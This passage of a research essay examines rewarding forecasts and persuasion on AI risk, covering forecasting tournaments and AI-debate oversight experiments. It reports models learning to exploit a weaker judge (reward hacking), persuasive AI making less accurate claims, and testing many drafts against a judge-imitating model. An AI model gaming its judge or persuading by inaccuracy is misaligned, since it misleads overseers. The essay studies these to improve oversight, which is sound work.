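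Someone also has to decide whether a piece of evidence is genuine and which answer it supports. Other traders would tend to approve evidence that helped their own bets, so Hossain and colleagues give the decision to a language model. Anyone who disagrees can put up money to challenge the ruling, and loses the money if the objection doesn't change the model's decision. On a question about AI risk, advocates would therefore have to persuade the language model.

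Even when an outside event settles the market, Hossain and colleagues still reward persuasion, because they measure the quality of evidence by how far it moves a language model's forecast, in either direction. If one item moves the model from 50% to 70% and the next moves it back, both count as good evidence and earn money, although they would earn nothing if submitted together. A trader could therefore profit by alternating between the two sides, as Grace's informant could. Hossain and colleagues argue that irrelevant or false evidence should not move a competent model's forecast, but concede that the model remains "a centralized point of failure".

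## Whether short-range accuracy can settle long-range disputes about AI

Several payment rules would give people more authority on long-range questions if they had been accurate on questions that resolve soon. Reciprocal scoring uses a panel chosen for past accuracy, and a funder could choose the judges of 2031 in the same way. This makes sense only if people who make good forecasts over a year or two also make good judgments about AI risk over eighty years. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock run with Josh Rosenberg. The institute held a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022 and has since begun to score the answers.

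### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in AI, biological risks, nuclear war or climate change.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI and other dangers would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by dates up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. They worked in four stages:

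1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

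Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote about five million words between them.

The recruiting call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered each participant $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained what the tournament rewarded.

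| What participants produced | What the institute paid for |
|---|---|
| Short-range forecasts | Accuracy under a proper scoring rule, with bonuses due in 2024 and 2030 from money already set aside |
| Explanations and comments | Usefulness, as judged by teammates' votes, with cash prizes for the winners |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say about long-range risks | Closeness to those groups' answers (reciprocal scoring) |
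| Their own estimates of long-range risks | Nothing |

The headline estimates for 2100 are therefore opinions that forecasters were not paid for. The small prizes for explanations rewarded persuasion. The recruiting call asked people to change others' views "in the right direction", but on the long-range questions, teammates had to vote without knowing which direction was right.

### What the two groups concluded about AI

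Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians. The figures for AI experts come from only about 30 people.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

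Before any discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. After discussion, the gap had shrunk by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The superforecasters' median also fell, moving away from the experts' initial estimate, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell by more.

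Karger is unsure whether persuasion or news about AI safety caused the fall. Dropouts may also have contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A superforecaster would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to move from 0.38% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament included a question closer to the funders' question. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070, at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' figures were 6% and 7%. Extending the deadline by a century cut the ratio between the groups from 6 to just over 2, so part of their dispute seems to be about how soon the danger would come. The groups agreed on some practical questions. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various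 risks, both gave AI the largest share.

People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the fifth who predicted best gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Among superforecasters, the corresponding medians were 0.088% and 0.38%. If skill at predicting others' answers is correlated with long-range accuracy, a funder should give the lower estimates more weight.

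There are reasons to doubt that it does. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. Projection could also produce the pattern. A forecaster who assumes that everyone shares their view will miss both groups' medians badly if their own estimate is 20% and come fairly close if it is 1%, whatever the true risk.

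The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. By 2024 the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are probably less easily swayed. But if the question's wording shifted their answers by even a small fraction of that factor, the effect would exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

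### Why so few minds changed

In the tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a psychological explanation: people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

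The first finding has an innocent explanation, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain this way. It shows that worried participants misjudged other people, but they could still be right about AI.

Weak incentives may also have contributed. Someone who heard a good argument about 2100 earned nothing by changing their estimate, and the prizes for explanations went to the ones teammates liked. No comparison group was offered stronger payments, so it is hard to tell how much the weak incentives mattered.

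Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. Their teammates were mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant repeatedly wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

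The dispute may also have had little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI would not change. But the pattern could also reflect a reasonable belief about AI itself, since advanced AI might make wars and engineered pandemics more likely.

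Recruitment probably widened the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement were already worried about AI. Some selection worked in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks.

### Searching for a question that would settle it

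The institute tested some of these explanations in a smaller project, which Rosenberg led and Karger described in 2024. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant at 25%.

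The two sides worked together for about eight weeks. They read background material, debated in writing and on video calls, and heard from outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 30. In Karger's view, they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged.

This makes it unlikely that limited discussion was the main reason for the tournament's result. However, the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be less likely than most to change their minds.

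Participants also forecast dozens of questions that would resolve within a few years and said how each answer would change their estimate for 2100. On average, they expected the best single question to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One question, for example, was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. These figures imply that if the finding never came, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

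The project considered one question at a time. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and several surprises in the same direction might change people's minds far more than one would. Participants may also have predicted their own reactions badly, and Karger knew of no good data on whether people can forecast how new information will affect them.

The two sides agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried participants an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. Such outcomes included extinction but also a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing, so these figures are not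 directly comparable with the risk estimates for 2100. Even so, many of the sceptics evidently thought AI was dangerous, but only in the distant future.

Karger traces much of the remaining dispute to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from cases such as the arrival of humans, which drove other species to extinction quite quickly. No benchmark result due by 2030 is likely to show which comparison fits AI.

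### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
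|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if these four events were independent, but rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. If we treat them as a single event, the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 4, which is still a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI improves.

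The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

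Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will have an excellent record until something unprecedented happens, such as an AI catastrophe.

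The institute then checked whether forecasters' short-range accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger had half expected this. Median short-range forecasts differed little between the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. If both sides give an event the same chance, its outcome can't show which side is right. The sides disagreed more about what would follow from AI's abilities. For example, AI experts gave a 25% chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

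The zero correlations come from 38 questions on many subjects over about three years, so they don't rule out a modest link. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

Waiting for the outcome of the extinction forecasts will provide very little evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were more accurate. Survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

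### Records from longer forecasts

Psychologists have some evidence about forecasts over decades, though not forecasts about AI. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) summarises an early study in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Those who most disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on longer-range forecasts in their own fields.

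Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. The forecasts concerned matters that change slowly, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecasts reached further ahead.

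This is some evidence that short-range accuracy predicts longer-range accuracy on the same subject. But the nuclear forecasters could consult at least four decades of history about which countries had sought nuclear weapons and which had given up, while forecasters of extinction from AI have no earlier cases.

### What forecasters think in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. The survey asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had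 closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both forecasts. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030 and the superforecasters expected 2028. By December 2026 the best public models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

The superforecasters on the 2026 panel are no longer more cautious than the experts about AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046. On the 2026 panel, which used a different definition, superforecasters who assumed that AGI would arrive this century gave a median date of 2047, and experts gave 2050.

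Some individuals have changed their minds too. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between the groups. The survey doesn't identify the cause, but visible progress in AI is an obvious candidate. Nine months of events may have narrowed this disagreement more than four months of paid debate narrowed the one over extinction.

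Agreement about progress need not bring agreement about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, with the same 10% death toll as in 2022, if progress to 2030 was slow or rapid. The median expert's answers were:

| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
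| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who holds these views might also think that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. If a run of surprising results raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, their estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rises from 3.6% to 6%. That change is meaningful for a funder, but far too small to close the gap between people who started at 0.1% and 25%.

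The choice of experts may matter more. AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The 2026 panel gave a lower figure even assuming rapid progress, although AI had advanced faster than the 2022 group expected. Much of the difference is probably because the newer panel consists of different people, including economists and policy researchers.

The panel's AGI question also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on opinion. Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, so the panel itself will decide whether its forecast was right. Readers can easily mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this kind of confusion in its *Introducing LEAP* after critics found it.

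The panel's next survey covered AI's benefits. Forecasters thought rapid AI progress could add about ten years to life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A funder deciding whether to slow AI down would have to weigh such gains against the risks, and forecasts of both depend on how capable AI becomes.

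### What a funder can still buy with a track record

Proper scoring rules and prediction markets remain useful for short-range questions. A funder that wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2028 can pay forecasters for accuracy, take the median of many forecasts, and check it against a simple trend. But it has no good reason yet to give the highest scorers' forecasts extra weight when the question is extinction by 2100.

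Paying for forecasts of precursors looks less promising than it did when Karger and colleagues proposed conditional trees. Participants in the adversarial collaboration searched hard for useful precursor questions, but did not expect the answer to any single one to change their minds much. A funder would do better to ask about combinations of events, such as AI passing several dangerous-capability tests while governments fail to respond.

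Reciprocal scoring depends even more on the choice of panel. If the penalty is $100 for every factor of ten between a forecast and the panel's median, an expert who honestly reports a belief of 3% loses about $90 with a panel of superforecasters, whose median is 0.38%, and nothing with a panel of AI experts, whose median is 3%. The funder cannot use overall accuracy in the tournament to choose between these panels. The funder could ask for predictions of both medians, as the institute did, but would then have two answers that differ by a factor of eight.

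A funder could also select judges for questions about 2070 by their accuracy on questions about 2027. In the tournament, accuracy was unrelated to views on long-range risk, so this would probably not favour worriers or sceptics. But the selected judges would be about as divided as the group they came from.

The same limit applies to paying authors for making readers' forecasts more accurate. Under this rule, a funder could reward an essay written in 2022 for explaining why language models would soon pass mathematics tests, but could not reward its argument from those abilities to human extinction without using a panel's judgment in place of the outcome. The tournament did not test this rule, because teammates' votes decided its prizes for explanations.

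An author doesn't need a track record to be paid for persuasion, though the Future Fund planned to use superforecasters as a check on its own staff. In the tournament held as the fund launched its prize, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts did to all four AI milestones that were later reached, so they would have been useful jurors mainly because they did not work for the fund.

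## Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones

A funder that pays for changed minds needs judges who respond more to true arguments than to false ones. Most economic models assume a judge who weighs evidence correctly, so they can't show whether real judges respond this way. Researchers can test this directly on questions with known answers by giving an advocate a true or false answer to defend and counting how often the judge ends up believing it.

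Most of these experiments come from research on supervising AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Systems trained to win these debates should learn to tell the truth, provided that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Persuasion prizes depend on much the same assumption.

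Researchers usually compare two set-ups. In a "consultancy", the judge hears a single advocate, who defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believed the advocate would therefore be right 50% of the time. In a debate, two advocates defend opposing answers and can attack each other's claims. An essay read without a rebuttal is like a consultancy, except that the author chose which side to defend.

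### Advocates who have read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue over questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Advocates could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Each advocate's score depended on the judge's final credence in their answer, so the study rewarded persuasion with points instead of money.

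Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a lone advocate argued for one answer. Advocates with a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the advocate hid key evidence that the judge failed to draw out and that an opponent could have supplied. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could answer the argument that had convinced them.

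*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI models as the advocates on similar stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers then made the advocates more persuasive by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and submit the one another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where it helped advocates with wrong answers more than those with right ones. A larger prize might attract more skilled writers, and whether that helped the funder could depend on whether anyone argued against them.

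Khan and colleagues limit their findings to cases where advocates can give the judge verified evidence. Without verified quotations, the advocate with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

Debate helped much less when the advocates had no text to quote that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks and found that debate gave better results than consultancy throughout. But on mathematics, science and logic questions, where judges and advocates had the same information, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than alone. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate.

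In another version of the experiment, the lone advocate chose which answer to defend, as the author of a prize essay does. The judges found the advocate equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction stories had no initial reason to favour either answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who did, 34 with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The AI model GPT-4o argued each side, using relevant sources. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains in both groups. Over 448 consultancies, accuracy fell slightly, from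 61.4% to 60.0%.

In the consultancies, true arguments were more likely than false ones to overcome a judge's first opinion. When the advocate disagreed with the judge and was right, the judge switched in 62 of 83 sessions (75%). When the advocate disagreed and was wrong, the judge switched in 71 of 140 (51%). A funder that paid for each of these changes of mind would therefore have paid for 62 switches to the right answer and 71 to the wrong one.

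This happened because the judges were usually right to begin with, so an advocate who disagreed with them was usually wrong. Suppose advocates are equally likely to defend the right or wrong answer. Paying for changed minds then rewards truth more often than falsehood only if

(success rate of true arguments) ÷ (success rate of false arguments) > the judge's starting odds of being right

In these consultancies, true arguments had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1, and the starting odds were 140 to 83, or about 1.7 to 1. The better informed a funder already is, the larger the advantage true arguments need. In the debates, about 74 changes of mind were towards the truth and 43 were away from it.

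*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges in each group to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. A lone advocate made no significant difference.

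This table shows human judges' accuracy before and after hearing the arguments. For the stories, the first figure is the accuracy judges could achieve without help.

| Subject | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories, human advocates | 50% → 74% | 50% → 84% |
| Science fiction stories, AI advocates | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Covid-19 claims | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Little-known science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

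Debate improved accuracy in all four experiments. A lone advocate helped only with the stories, where the judge had no strong opinion and could rely on the quotations.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

### Style and group pressure

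Even in a debate, how an advocate argues may influence the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's thinking. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. That is slightly more than the gain from debate in the Covid-19 experiment.

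The researchers kept only the debates in which a trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Judges who noticed which side was using a trick were less likely to choose that side, but only about 30% noticed.

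Adding judges can help if they decide separately. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes, weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Individual accuracy stayed at about 62% when judges discussed the debate with each other.

Discussion did harm in some panels of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges with a correct minority answer gave it up 17% of the time, while those with a wrong one switched to the right answer only 9% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. Nobody has shown that grantmakers who share an employer and a reading list behave like copies of one model, but a funder could easily choose a more varied panel.

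### Paid persuaders and misleading facts

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like a real scheme that pays for persuasion. Some of its 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Others, the persuaders, chatted with them during the quiz and earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting, which was wrong about half the time. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person.

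| Persuader | Quiz takers who chose a correct answer it promoted | Quiz takers who chose a wrong answer it promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong ones. If persuaders promote right and wrong answers equally often, about 29% of the payments to humans would reward a wrong answer, compared with 34% for Claude. These figures make the persuaders look better than they were, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without any help.

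Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, which the researchers link to people discovering that it was unreliable. The judges of an essay prize on AI risk would not get that chance, because they do not find out which of the essays that convinced them were wrong.

People often respond to how much evidence a persuader offers, even when they cannot check it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The most effective of eight strategies was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. On average, strategies moved opinions by a further 0.3 points for each checkable claim they added to the conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25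 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 when told to use other strategies.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Where special training or instructions made the models more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. A funder therefore can't assume that a more persuasive advocate is a more accurate one. An essay packed with statistics may be both more convincing and less reliable than a shorter one. However, the researchers compared methods of persuasion rather than individual claims, so their results don't show that a false claim persuades better than a true one.

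### Rewarding approval over and over

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that a judge approves of, which repeatedly rewards them for persuading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. As training continued, the judge approved more answers, but fewer were correct, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The paper also cites Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human approval can make AI systems give convincing but wrong answers.

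Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the judge withheld from the solver. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of declining. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left it too little room to explain a real error.

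Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a judge benefits from a critic that can agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of AI models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, which tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

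### From answer keys to AI risk

These experiments probably overstate how much debate would help a funder judge AI risk. The advocates had usually read the story or the scientific papers, so a debate could pass on what they knew. AI researchers also know things that a funder does not, and a debate between them might well reveal whether a particular safety test was sound. But none of them knows what will happen by 2070. On that question, the best guide may be the 2024 tests that gave judges and advocates the same information, in which debate helped little or not at all.

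Quotations also do less to settle disputes about what the facts imply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, for example, the sceptics and worriers disagreed partly about which historical comparison fits AI, and either side could support its choice with accurate quotations.

In nearly all the experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is wrong. A funder has to choose from a range of probabilities, and the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament ended less than three percentage points apart on extinction by 2100. If rhetoric moved a funder's probability estimate by even a third as much as it moved verdicts on the detective stories, the shift would be as large as the gap between those two groups.

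The judges also differed from the people who would judge an AI prize. Most were members of the public who spent ten or fifteen minutes on a question, and about a quarter of the Covid-19 debates ended with a changed answer. Well-informed people like those in the eight-week project, who hardly changed their estimates, may be harder than these judges both to mislead and to correct.

### What a prize could borrow

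The most consistent finding is that judges do better when someone rebuts the argument they are judging. Open Philanthropy's rules did not require its judges to read rebuttals such as Zvi Mowshowitz's. A funder could commission a critique of every finalist's essay before its judges record their credences. The critic should know more about the subject than the judges and be free to say the essay is right. A critic paid only when the judges rejected an essay would have a reason to attack sound essays too.

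The funder could also make essays easier to check. It could require an exact quotation or a link to the data for every important factual claim, and pay someone to check a random sample. A length limit would discourage authors from overwhelming the judges with evidence.

Judges also need time. Michael and colleagues suggest making them wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing their minds. This is another reason for funders to wait for rebuttals before paying. Recording the judges' credences again later might also help. In the political experiment, only about 40% of the change in opinion remained a month after a conversation, although nobody has tested whether the effects of true arguments last longer than those of false ones.

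The panel should include people with relevant knowledge and different backgrounds, who give their credences separately before any discussion.

Finally, a funder could test its judges before offering any money. It could take unpublished experiments on AI systems, randomly assign advocates to argue for the true result or a false one, and count how often each kind of argument changes the judges' minds. Suppose true arguments did so 60% of the time and false ones 40%, a ratio of 1.5. If the judges' first guesses were right two thirds of the time, the odds of a correct first guess would be 2 to 1. Because 1.5 is less than 2, paying for changed minds would reward false arguments more often than true ones. The funder could then add critics and rerun the test to see whether the ratio rose above 2.

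## What changes when AI systems write the arguments and forecasts

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest drew 135 essays and excluded text written by AI. A funder that ran the same contest today might receive thousands, because AI has made research and writing cheap. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the system took five minutes and $8 to produce a probability of 7%, an explanation and 212 sources. A thousand essays at that price would cost $8,000, while Open Philanthropy's top prizes were $50,000 each.

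A ban on AI-written entries would be hard to enforce. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to cheat on a summarising job. It also cites evidence that academics use these models for peer reviews.

### Picking the luckiest draft

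An author with a thousand drafts can test each one on an AI model that imitates the judge, then submit the draft that shifts that model's judgment the most. Khan and colleagues' AI debaters did something similar when they picked the most convincing of up to 16 versions of an argument.

Suppose the judge starts at 15%. Differences in the drafts' evidence move the judge's log-odds up or down by about 0.1, while differences in wording and tone, which are not evidence, move the log-odds by about 0.5. Both figures are standard deviations of normal distributions. The table shows the typical effect of the most convincing draft.

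| Drafts tested | Judge's credence after reading the best one | Credence its evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 28% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 39% | 15.6% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 15.8% |

About 96% of the best draft's advantage comes from wording and tone. Testing a hundred drafts would typically be enough to pass the Future Fund's 35% threshold and win $500,000. An entry fee would limit how many essays people submit, but not how many drafts they test privately.

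These figures assume that the imitation reacts exactly like the real judge. If only half of the effect of wording carries over to the real judge, the best of 1,000 drafts moves the judge to 29%, and if none of it does, to 16%. Funders therefore have a reason to keep their judges' names secret, as Open Philanthropy did, and to have a second panel with different tastes read the finalists.

A funder that screens entries with a popular AI model loses much of this protection, since authors can test their essays on the same model before submitting them. But a funder with 10,000 essays may have little choice, because reading them at an hour each would take one person about five years of full-time work.

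Paying authors for their readers' accuracy would remove the temptation to mislead readers on questions that resolve. An author who believed the probability was 16% would lose 0.10 on average by moving a reader's forecast from 15% to 48%.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

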